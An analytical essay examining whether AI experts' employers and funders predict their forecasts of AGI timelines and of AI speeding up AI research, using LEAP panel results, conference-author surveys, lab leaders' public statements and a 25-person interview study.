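# Do Employers and Funders Predict What Experts Say About AI Progress?

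## The experts, their claims and how an employer could matter

Experts disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence will match human abilities across the board, which most of them call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience in Davos that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several sciences within two years (Fortune, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year, in a conversation at Stanford published that June (McDowell, 2026). In the same spring, the median expert on the large Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave the year 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

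Amodei and Hassabis lead businesses that sell AI, so outsiders have reason to discount what they say. But there is also reason to listen, because both men see new models before the public does, and Hassabis had settled on AGI as his life's work more than 30 years ago, long before he had a company to promote. Does an expert's affiliation, meaning their current employer or main funder, predict what they say about AI progress? If it does, what produces the link?

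### Four groups that overlap

Lab staff work for frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. They range from chief executives to junior engineers, and many own shares in their employer. Academics hold university posts, and their standing depends on peer review and grants. Safety-funded researchers have a post or a grant funded by donors concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. Most work at nonprofits, and some at universities. Industry sceptics have made careers in AI or the technology business and doubt that current methods will soon produce human-level AI. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems. Fortune presented him and Hassabis as counterweights to Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

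People move between these groups, and some belong to two at once. LeCun kept his professorship at New York University through some twelve years at Meta, then left Meta to start an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton split his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade, until he left Google in 2023 and began to warn the public about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Anyone who sorts experts by current employer would have moved Hinton to a different group when he resigned, even if his views had not changed.

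No group of experts is an obvious neutral judge of the others. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours of what five types of expert forecast, starts from the problem that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". 80,000 Hours itself takes money from donors who worry about AI risk.

### What kind of claim it is

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the date depends heavily on the level. The LEAP researchers asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Hassabis's standard is the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system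 only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity by itself. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts something narrower, an "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's own median for that was mid-2028. The dates 2028, 2030 and 2050 are therefore answers to different questions. Definitions probably don't explain the gap between Hassabis and the panel, though, since his standard looks about as high as theirs.

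An acceleration judgment is a claim about whether, and how much, AI is speeding up AI research. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported on experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year, and that AI-driven research could become a runaway loop. LEAP's organisers have asked their panel about the same mechanism, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

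An expert can judge that AI is greatly accelerating research and still have a long timeline. For example, a researcher may find that AI has doubled the speed at which her team writes code but still expect AGI in the 2040s, because she thinks a shortage of computing power or new ideas is holding the field back. Timelines and acceleration judgments also rest on different evidence. Lab staff can observe the current pace of their own work, which outsiders mostly can't, but nobody can observe future progress. If inside knowledge affects what experts say, the effect should therefore appear first in acceleration judgments.

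The setting of a claim matters as much as its subject. When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said the word was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as it once had been. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the announcement as marketing. Whether or not Brockman was sincere, nobody can score his claim, because he attached no test to it.

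A chief executive's interview has some of the same features. Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage at Davos for a session called "The Day After AGI". An executive on that stage is talking to investors, customers, recruits and governments at once, and journalists will repeat the boldest line. But the executive is also putting their reputation behind the forecast, and may have spent the previous week with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

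An anonymous survey respondent, by contrast, has no incentive to shade an answer, but also none to think about it for more than thirty seconds. Small changes of wording can shift survey results substantially, and the sample may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field; *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, discusses both problems. So when an interviewee forecasts 2030 and a survey yields 2050, the two differ in audience, information and seniority as well as employer. The interviews are still worth using, because Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and judged lab leaders only a little too optimistic, while most other people underestimated the pace of progress.

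### Medians, superforecasters and scoring rules

Researchers usually report a survey's median, which has two meanings here. One person's median forecast is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A panel's median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order. LEAP's 2050 is a median in both senses, and it applies only if a majority of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. A median doesn't show how widely the answers vary, or whether the early dates come mostly from people with one kind of employer.

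Superforecasters are people who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, where participants put probabilities on events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term for the top performers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. LEAP includes superforecasters as a comparison group. They are useful for questions about affiliation because their reputation depends on being right, however AI develops. But their record comes largely from geopolitics, and Todd found that they fell furthest behind on recent AI progress.

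A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters so that they expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The most familiar example penalizes forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who gives an event probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If a forecaster privately thinks the chance is 30 percent and reports 30 percent, her average loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, the lowest she can get. If she reports 60 percent to please her employer, her average loss rises to 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30.

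A scoring rule can look fair and still reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose an expert thinks an event has a 30 percent chance, and her penalty is the plain error rather than its square. Her average penalty would be 0.42 if she said 30 percent and only 0.30 if she said zero, so the rule would reward her for overstating her doubts. Even under a proper scoring rule, a few hundred dollars for accuracy won't move someone who thinks their forecast affects shares worth millions, and nobody can score a 2050 forecast until 2050.

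### What goes into a stated claim

Up to four things shape what a person says about AI progress. The first is their starting belief about how hard AGI is, which they held before the latest evidence. Public evidence, such as released models and published test results, shifts that belief. Private evidence, which only lab staff can see, may shift it further. It includes facts about unreleased models and internal productivity data. The last is slant, the gap between what the person privately believes and what they say.

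Public evidence alone can change forecasts quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast dates more than a year earlier in one quarter, largely because new models were handling longer software tasks than they had expected. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis shortened his estimate from 3–5 years in early 2026 to 2–3 years by October, though other outlets report different starting points. He had the same employer throughout, so a change of employer can't explain the shift.

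An employer can still influence what an expert says at any of the other points, and an outsider would hear the same claim in each case. The table uses an invented example in which a university researcher says AGI will arrive in 2045 and a lab employee says 2030.

| Who is speaking | Starting belief | After public evidence | After private evidence | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
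| Lab employee, if interest is at work | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 | 2030 |
| Lab employee, if private evidence is at work | 2050 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Lab employee, if sorting is at work | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |

When a lab employee publicly disagrees with an academic out of self-interest, the employee privately agrees with the academic. When the disagreement comes from private evidence, the employee has seen something that would also change the academic's view if the lab released it. When it comes from sorting, the employee already disagreed with the academic before joining the lab and took the job partly for that reason.

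### Three explanations and a fourth possibility

The interest explanation is that money and career concerns shape what people say. This needn't involve lying, since an executive can choose a looser definition of AGI or leave out caveats. These concerns can also shape what people believe. Someone whose shares gain from fast progress may read the public evidence generously and sincerely predict an early date. Because that prediction matches the person's belief, it has no slant, and a promise of anonymity wouldn't change it.

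It is not always clear which way experts' interests push their forecasts. Early dates can attract investors, but alarm may benefit AI companies too. Josh Marshall argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* that a regulatory slowdown would roughly preserve the leading labs' advantage while they prepare to sell shares to the public. The other groups have interests too. A safety-funded researcher's next grant may depend on the danger seeming near, an academic's papers have to get past sceptical reviewers, and a sceptic with a rival company has a product to sell. The claim that interests shape forecasts predicts nothing if it can explain any forecast, so its defenders have to state beforehand who gains from which date.

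The private-evidence explanation assumes that lab staff are better informed. Hassabis relied on it at Stanford when he said that the leading labs should inform regulation because "they're seeing what's actually at the coalface". In the same conversation he said he suspected ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of the industry's messaging. That supports the explanation that interests shape what experts say, though he competes with the people he was describing. He also said that the public can use nearly everything the frontier labs have after a delay of a few months. If he's right, private evidence can explain the difference in forecasts only if a few months' head start justifies predicting a date some twenty years earlier.

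Sorting means that people join or leave employers because of beliefs they already hold. Founders are the extreme case. Someone who expected AGI in 2150 is unlikely to have written DeepMind's original business plan, whose first step was "solve intelligence". Ordinary recruits also choose where to work, and donors who fear an AI catastrophe will tend to fund applicants who think one plausible. If sorting were the only mechanism, experts' employers would predict their forecasts well even if no employer had changed anyone's mind.

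The three can operate together. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) links the divide between labs and universities to incentives, culture and closeness to the newest systems, which is consistent with all three.

Affiliation may also explain little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Individual experts do disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. But "industry professionals" is a much wider category than frontier-lab staff, and an industry-wide average could hide a real difference at a handful of companies. The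 contrast between 2030 and 2050 also compares a couple of chief executives with the middle of a large panel, and running a lab might affect what someone says about AI much more than working at one does.

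## What surveys show about timelines and employers

If working for an AI company changed people's forecasts a great deal, researchers should be able to detect it in a large survey by comparing median forecasts by employer. They have been asking AI experts for timelines since long before the current boom, but most of the older surveys are poorly suited to this comparison.

### Surveys of conference authors

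The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was about 2060 in each of the first two rounds and 2047 in 2023, when 2,778 researchers replied. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2047 figure. The median moved more than a decade earlier in little over a year, during which ChatGPT came out and most researchers presumably stayed in the same jobs.

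The wording of the question mattered even more. In the same 2023 round, the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, although that sounds like nearly the same event. AI Impacts didn't release the results of the 2024 round until 2026, so those answers were more than a year old when they appeared.

Conference authors work in universities and in companies, so these samples include both. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which reviews the earlier surveys, lists patterns related to seniority, subfield and attitudes to AI safety, and none related to the respondent's employer.

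Surveys like these can detect large gaps between groups. In the 2016 round, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Nobody has reported a gap nearly that large between university and company researchers, but that may only be because few people have looked.

*Visions, Values, Voices*, a 2025 survey led by Cian O'Donovan of University College London, sampled more widely, drawing its AI researchers from a broad search of the literature. It found a link between researchers' views on safety and governance and whether they think human-level AI is inevitable. O'Donovan's team didn't ask for forecasts, so the survey can't settle anything about timelines.

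### How LEAP works

LEAP's organisers designed it to compare four groups of experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. They found computer scientists through citation counts, university rankings and top-rated papers at two leading conferences. They found economists through publications on AI and technology, conference programmes and an existing panel of prominent economists. The industry group came mainly from the teams behind leading AI models and from the technical staff of AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. The policy group came from think tanks that work on AI.

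The organisers then classified participants by their current main affiliation, as a test of whether affiliation predicts views requires. A much-cited academic who had moved to OpenAI, for example, counts as industry.

| Category | Experts on the panel | Who they include | People invited | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions | 719 | 8.5% |
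| Economics | 68 | 54 professors | 773 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 76 | 20 staff of five leading AI companies | 1,640 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 119 | 75 staff of well-known institutions such as Brookings and RAND | 881 | 10.9% |

The second column counts the 339 experts by current affiliation, while the last two count people by how the organisers found them, so the columns don't match exactly. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the same questions.

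Each monthly LEAP survey has five or six questions. An expert earns $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one. Superforecasters earn half as much and spent 90 minutes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risk from AI, supported LEAP, so this survey too has a funder with an interest in the subject.

The organisers offer prizes for accuracy on top of the flat fee. They score a probability by its squared error, the proper scoring rule described earlier. Many questions instead ask for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, which need a different rule. For the 25th percentile, the penalty per unit of error is three times as large for guessing too high as for guessing too low. A forecaster therefore does best by giving her true 25th percentile, the number she thinks has a 25 percent chance of being too high.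 The penalties reverse for the 75th percentile and are equal for the median.

The organisers concede that the incentive to be honest can weaken if only the top performers win prizes, because extreme forecasts then have a better chance of winning. The prizes still give a stronger incentive than a flat participation fee, which is all that many earlier surveys offered.

Every question also has rules for deciding the answer. To determine robotaxis' share of American ride-hailing trips, the organisers will use the companies' reports or, if those are missing, consult at least three specialists from outside the panel. Where no hard data exist, the panel will estimate the true value when the date arrives.

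### The case that affiliation explains little

The strongest evidence is a test that the LEAP researchers ran on the first three waves in 2025. They used the 14 questions on which one direction clearly means faster progress, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist, and left out questions like employment, where it is unclear how faster progress would change the answer. Most of the 14 asked about more than one year, and many asked for three percentiles, which made 68 forecasts in all. Comparing the six pairs of categories on each forecast gave 408 comparisons.

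For each comparison, the researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks two groups' forecasts together and checks whether one group's forecasts tend to rank higher than chance would explain. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. About 20 would have been significant by chance if the categories didn't differ at all.

Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected AI to assist with 9 percent of American work hours or less in 2030, and another quarter expected 30 percent or more. A quarter also expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 10 percent or less of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 50 percent or more. Because the categories of experts gave such similar answers, most of this disagreement must be between people in the same line of work. The LEAP researchers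 note that the similarity between categories conflicts with the popular idea that economists doubt AI progress while AI company staff expect a lot of it.

A second survey from the same institute had a similar result. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals, who took about eight hours each. Respondents estimated how likely it was that AI progress by 2030 would best match a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario. The middle half of economists' answers ran from 17 to 60 percent for the slow scenario and from 7 to 20 percent for the rapid one. For the industry and policy professionals, whom the researchers combined into one group of AI experts, the ranges were about 17 to 60 percent and 5 to 20 percent. Knowing which group a respondent belonged to would have been almost no help in predicting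 their answer.

The groups did differ in their economic forecasts. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, versus 5.3 percent for the AI experts. Even here, Karger and colleagues judged the differences between groups small compared with the disagreement within them.

In the spring 2026 wave of LEAP, the median year for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Over the preceding nine months, both groups had raised their ratings of how much AI will affect society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups seem to have been responding to new evidence.

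Taken together, these results make it hard to believe that broad professional categories determine what experts think. They say less about frontier-lab staff.

### How few lab staff answered

Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so the number at frontier labs may be lower. Another 21 worked for other prominent AI companies or had contributed to leading models. The remaining 35 entered the category by other routes, such as referrals or a move out of academia.

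A comparison of these 20 people with the other 319 experts on a single question would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.65 standard deviations at the 5 percent significance threshold. The standard deviation is the usual unit for how widely answers spread. The gap between the two group averages has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/319), or about 0.23 standard deviations, and the true gap has to be about 2.8 times that (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance).

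This is a large gap. If forecasts follow a bell curve, the typical lab employee expects faster progress than about 74 percent of the other experts. The gap is roughly as big as the one between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters on robotaxis. The median expert expected robotaxis to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent.

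Smaller gaps would usually go undetected. On average across LEAP's questions, a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. A gap of that size between the 20 lab employees and everyone else would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. Combining many questions would help somewhat, but the lab employees' answers would all come from the same 20 people, so their personal quirks wouldn't average out.

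The test of the 408 comparisons was much less sensitive than this, because it compared whole categories. With 76 industry respondents and 76 computer scientists, the averages have to differ by about 0.45 standard deviations for a test to detect the difference reliably. Only 20 of the industry respondents were lab employees. If the other 56 held the same views as the computer scientists, the lab employees would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations to produce that gap. The typical lab employee would then expect faster progress than roughly 95 percent of the academics. So the test can rule out an enormous difference between labs and universities, but probably not a large one.

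All these figures make LEAP look slightly better than it should, because they are based on the assumption that every expert answered every survey. In fact, 23 percent fewer experts completed the second wave than the first.

### Who stayed away

The lab staff who answered may not be typical. By the institute's count, 18 percent of the people it first invited worked at a top AI lab, but only 8 percent of those who answered the first wave did. That implies that lab staff took part at about two-fifths the rate of everyone else. They may have been busier, their employers may have discouraged it, or the $167 payment may have meant less to them. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has put much of its money into AI risk, were overrepresented, at 14 percent of invitees and 28 percent of respondents.

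The LEAP researchers corrected for this with raking, a standard polling method that gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones. Raking raised the lab staff's share to 16 percent but barely changed the forecasts. The typical median didn't move, and the largest shift for experts was 0.38 standard deviations.

That is reassuring about the overall medians, but it doesn't help much with lab staff. Raking makes each lab employee who answered count for about twice as much, and it assumes they think like the colleagues who declined. If the people closest to the newest models were the least willing to take part, weighting the others could not recover their views. The researchers also left the weights out of their significance tests, so the 408 comparisons don't correct for the lopsided sample.

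The researchers mention that several panellists skip questions because they have insider information. This is honest, and a sensible rule when there are prizes for accuracy. But it removes insiders' answers from the questions where inside knowledge would matter, so a survey like this will tend to understate the effect of private evidence.

LEAP may also understate slant. It reports group medians and quotes panellists without naming them, so a lab employee gains little by exaggerating there. If company staff talk up AI on stage but give their real views in a survey, their LEAP answers would look much like everyone else's, and an outsider who only heard them speak in public would still get a false picture.

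### Why 408 tests are fewer than they look

Of the 408 tests, 32 (7.8 percent) were significant, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 20 significant results on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 32 is 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chance would produce a count at least that high less than once in a hundred tries. On this reading, the categories do differ a little, although the researchers described the result as similar to chance.

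But the tests are far from independent. Each person gave six forecasts on the robotaxi question alone, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for both 2027 and 2030. An expert who expects many robotaxis in 2027 will also expect many in 2030, and her three percentiles will tend to move together. The pairs of categories also overlap. If the industry respondents happened to be unusually optimistic, they would look different from economists, computer scientists and policy staff, and one accident of recruitment would produce three differences.

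Nobody can calculate exactly how many independent tests the 408 are equivalent to without the individual answers. If the number is about 68, and it could well be lower, then 7.8 percent is only about one standard deviation above 5 percent, which is unremarkable.

The total also doesn't show which pairs of categories the 32 differences came from. If they were spread evenly, each pair would have about five, which fits the idea that the categories differ little. If they all came from industry and economics, those two categories would differ on nearly half of their 68 forecasts. These patterns would support opposite conclusions about employers. A better analysis would combine each expert's answers into a single score for how much progress she expects, then compare the scores of lab staff with those of others.

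The choice of questions also limits the test. Several of the 14 concern electricity, private investment, the use of AI for companionship or barriers to adoption. Someone who works at a lab probably knows more than an outsider about the next model, but has no special insight into how many people will use it for companionship. A test with a larger share of questions about what AI systems can do would have a better chance of finding a difference.

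### What share of the panel will agree?

Many readers, and apparently some panellists, misunderstood the question behind one of LEAP's most quoted results. The first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030, including a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can compete with and surpass the best human minds. The white paper originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance.

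The question actually asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of progress. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mismatch. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, then set out the mathematics, distinguishing the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that the panel will call it rapid, and the share of panellists who will do so.

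An expert's forecast of the share of a panel that will see rapid progress can differ widely from the probability she gives it herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20 percent to see it even if it doesn't. She should then forecast a share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Under the same assumptions, an expert who forecasts a share of 23 percent believes that rapid progress has only about a 4 percent chance.

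Perhaps no panellist did this calculation. The scenarios run to several pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted that he had answered as if the question asked for the plain probability. The average of 23 percent therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

The institute accepted the point about wording and corrected the white paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will pick the rapid scenario. But the researchers defended the design. They want to score forecasts, and people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so they will use the panel's vote to decide. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, added that the format separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what the panel will conclude, and that the issue had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the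 report still holds and suggested asking both kinds of question, so that researchers learn what experts believe and can still score their forecasts.

Karger favours the format because it filters out personal opinion, but it will also filter out any difference of opinion that comes from an employer. That is a reason to worry about using it to compare employers. A lab employee who privately expects rapid progress and an economist who doesn't would have to predict the votes of the same panel, and both were told in the survey that only 15 percent of its members came from industry. If both are good at predicting other people's views, their answers should be closer together than their beliefs.

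This weakens the category test only to a limited extent, because only three of the 14 questions took this form. But one of the three was the broadest question about AI capabilities in the first wave. Bouchard separately criticized that question because even its slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, which left no suitable option for panellists who expected less.

The spring 2026 question about AGI has a similar structure, since it asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A forecaster who thinks experts will be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should name a later year than the one in which she expects it. So the median of 2050 may be somewhat later than when the panel expects AGI itself. This doesn't affect the comparison with superforecasters, who answered the same question, but it widens the apparent gap with a chief executive who says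 when he thinks AGI will come.

### The panel and the people who run the labs

The gap is large under any interpretation. The LEAP researchers collected lab leaders' public predictions up to August 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in December 2024 that AI might surpass any single human by the end of 2025.

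In the spring of 2026, by contrast, the median expert gave only a 25 percent chance that the panel would recognise AGI by 2039, and a 75 percent chance that it would by 2065, even assuming it would do so before 2100.

Predictions about jobs also differed. Amodei had suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2 percent between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, less than the 6.8 percent that the recent trend implies. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4 percent or more, so some of the panel held a milder version of Amodei's view.

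The researchers summarise the lab leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but their own list includes a later estimate. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end, which means between 2030 and 2035. The four leaders have much the same job and similar financial reasons to sound confident, yet their predictions differed by up to a decade. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't compare these statements directly with LEAP's questions because the definitions differ.

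The panellists interpreted lab leaders' claims differently. When asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, many of the experts who thought it likely cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one. They treated his remark as a sign of private evidence. Others ignored it or put it down to self-interest, and one dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Outside experts therefore disagree partly because some trust lab leaders more than others do.

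None of this shows whether the leaders are typical of their own staff. The 20 panelists from leading companies might agree with them or be close to the median of 2050, and we can't tell which from medians for whole categories.

Later waves have so far done little to fill the gap. The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, dealt with AI research and development, where lab staff have the most direct experience. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of that wave and of the spring 2026 timelines compare experts only with superforecasters and the public. The researchers said in the white paper that they planned to study what drives disagreement among experts. They could publish the lab employees' forecasts separately, with the number of people beside each figure, using data they already have.

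## What lab researchers and academics say about AI speeding up AI research

LEAP's organisers haven't published lab employees' forecasts separately, so the most direct comparison of lab staff with academics comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether AI will automate the work of building better AI. Researchers at frontier labs mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to achieve this, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The effect of inside knowledge should appear first in judgments like these, about AI speeding up AI research.

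### Who took part

Field conducted the interviews in August and September 2025 under Krueger's supervision, and the team published the results in March 2026. About one in seven of the 182 people they invited agreed to be interviewed.

Seven participants came from a literature search for papers on AI-assisted research and intelligence explosions, by both critics and defenders of the idea. Eight came from relevant workshops at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other ten came through personal contacts. Field asked early participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, and also used connections from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study.

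| Affiliation | Participants | Who they were | View of the path to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 7 | Research scientists | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at frontier labs | 4 | Research scientists | Mixed |
| Universities | 9 | 3 professors, 1 postdoc, 5 PhD students | Spread out, several expecting major obstacles |
| Other companies and nonprofits | 5 | 3 research scientists, a startup founder, a forecaster | Mostly major obstacles |

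Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 core questions, with room for follow-ups. Participants were anonymous and could review their quotes before publication. Field gave everyone the same definitions. An intelligence explosion meant AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. Automated AI research meant something much weaker, namely systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models.

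Field then read the transcripts and grouped recurring statements into themes. To classify each person's overall position, the team gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, one transcript at a time and let it answer that the position was unclear.

### A clear path or a breakthrough

Field (2026) reports in a follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that 12 of the 21 participants who took a clear position expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. The other nine thought something was missing, such as memory, creativity or research taste.

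Participants disagreed mostly about how hard it would be to automate coming up with research ideas. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field. The student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to do this, so there is little to train a model on, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. A professor disagreed, saying that much of AI research is a huge search through design choices that a computer can run by itself, and saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

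Some academics were optimistic, and some sceptics were close to the labs. The same PhD student expected AI researchers to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

The groups also agreed on a lot. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI starts as a coding assistant, becomes a collaborator, and then runs whole research projects. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of AI recursively improving itself.

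Some current or former lab staff also had doubts. Field and colleagues found scepticism about explosive growth in 16 transcripts, but only 14 participants had never worked at a frontier lab, so at least two of the sceptics must have worked at one. One lab researcher thought people wrongly imagined self-improvement suddenly starting to work one day, when it was already happening gradually.

### How participants explained the divide

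Participants had their own theories of why labs and universities disagree, and these match the three explanations that affiliation research has to separate.

Several pointed to daily exposure. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and remember arguments that progress would stall turning out to be wrong. This evidence isn't necessarily secret, since anyone can look up old predictions that failed, but it probably feels different to have watched them fail from inside a lab.

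One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that academics who bring up the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk being derided as "a bit of a crackpot", and one lab researcher suggested that academics avoid the topic for fear of losing funding. Participants reported that lab leaders, by contrast, raise the subject themselves and encourage staff to discuss it.

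If that is right, some academics are biased too, and they may privately expect faster progress than they admit to colleagues. The labs could still be wrong, but the two groups' beliefs would be closer than their public statements suggest.

The more sceptical participants said labs have a financial reason to promise too much, because they answer to investors rather than peer reviewers. A startup founder, explaining why labs will keep releasing their models, said labs need to raise $20 billion a year and have to manage investors' expectations.

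Finally, participants at labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. This remark deserves some weight because it is awkward for the people who made it, since consensus inside a lab is weaker evidence than it looks if believers go to labs. The professor's complaint about academic scepticism deserves less weight because it came from the participant who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and so was criticising colleagues who disagreed.

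The interviews can't show which of these causes matters most. Field asked participants what had brought them to their research, but the question list didn't cover what they had believed about AI progress before taking their current job. The four former lab researchers might have helped, since an employer's pressure should fade after someone leaves, but their mixed views could fit any of the explanations.

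### How much 25 interviews can show

Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random, and they make no claim about the consensus among AI researchers in general. The sample was also very small. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the seven lab researchers (86 percent) and three of the nine academics (33 percent) had seen a clear path. By an exact test, a difference at least that large would still occur about 6 percent of the time if affiliation had no effect.

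The two groups differed in job level as well as employer. Six of the nine academics were PhD students or a postdoc, while all the lab participants were research scientists. Location may also matter. A professor from China reported that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and several participants with European perspectives described similar doubts. Some of the apparent effect of working at a lab could therefore come from living in Silicon Valley.

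Recruitment could have distorted the comparison in either direction. Most of the academics had published or presented on related subjects, so they had probably thought about automated research more than their typical colleague, who may be even more sceptical or have no opinion. The MATS contacts came from a community that takes the prospect of automated research seriously, and would have widened the divide if they were mainly in the lab group. The participant table lists people's jobs but not how the team found them.

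The coding has problems too. Field developed the themes alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the statements the same way. The team's published example prompt also gave Claude each participant's type of organization along with the transcript. If Claude associates lab staff with confidence and academics with doubt, it could have classified ambiguous answers accordingly and produced some of the divide it was supposed to measure. Rerunning the classification without the affiliations would be an easy way to check this, although some transcripts would still reveal the employer.

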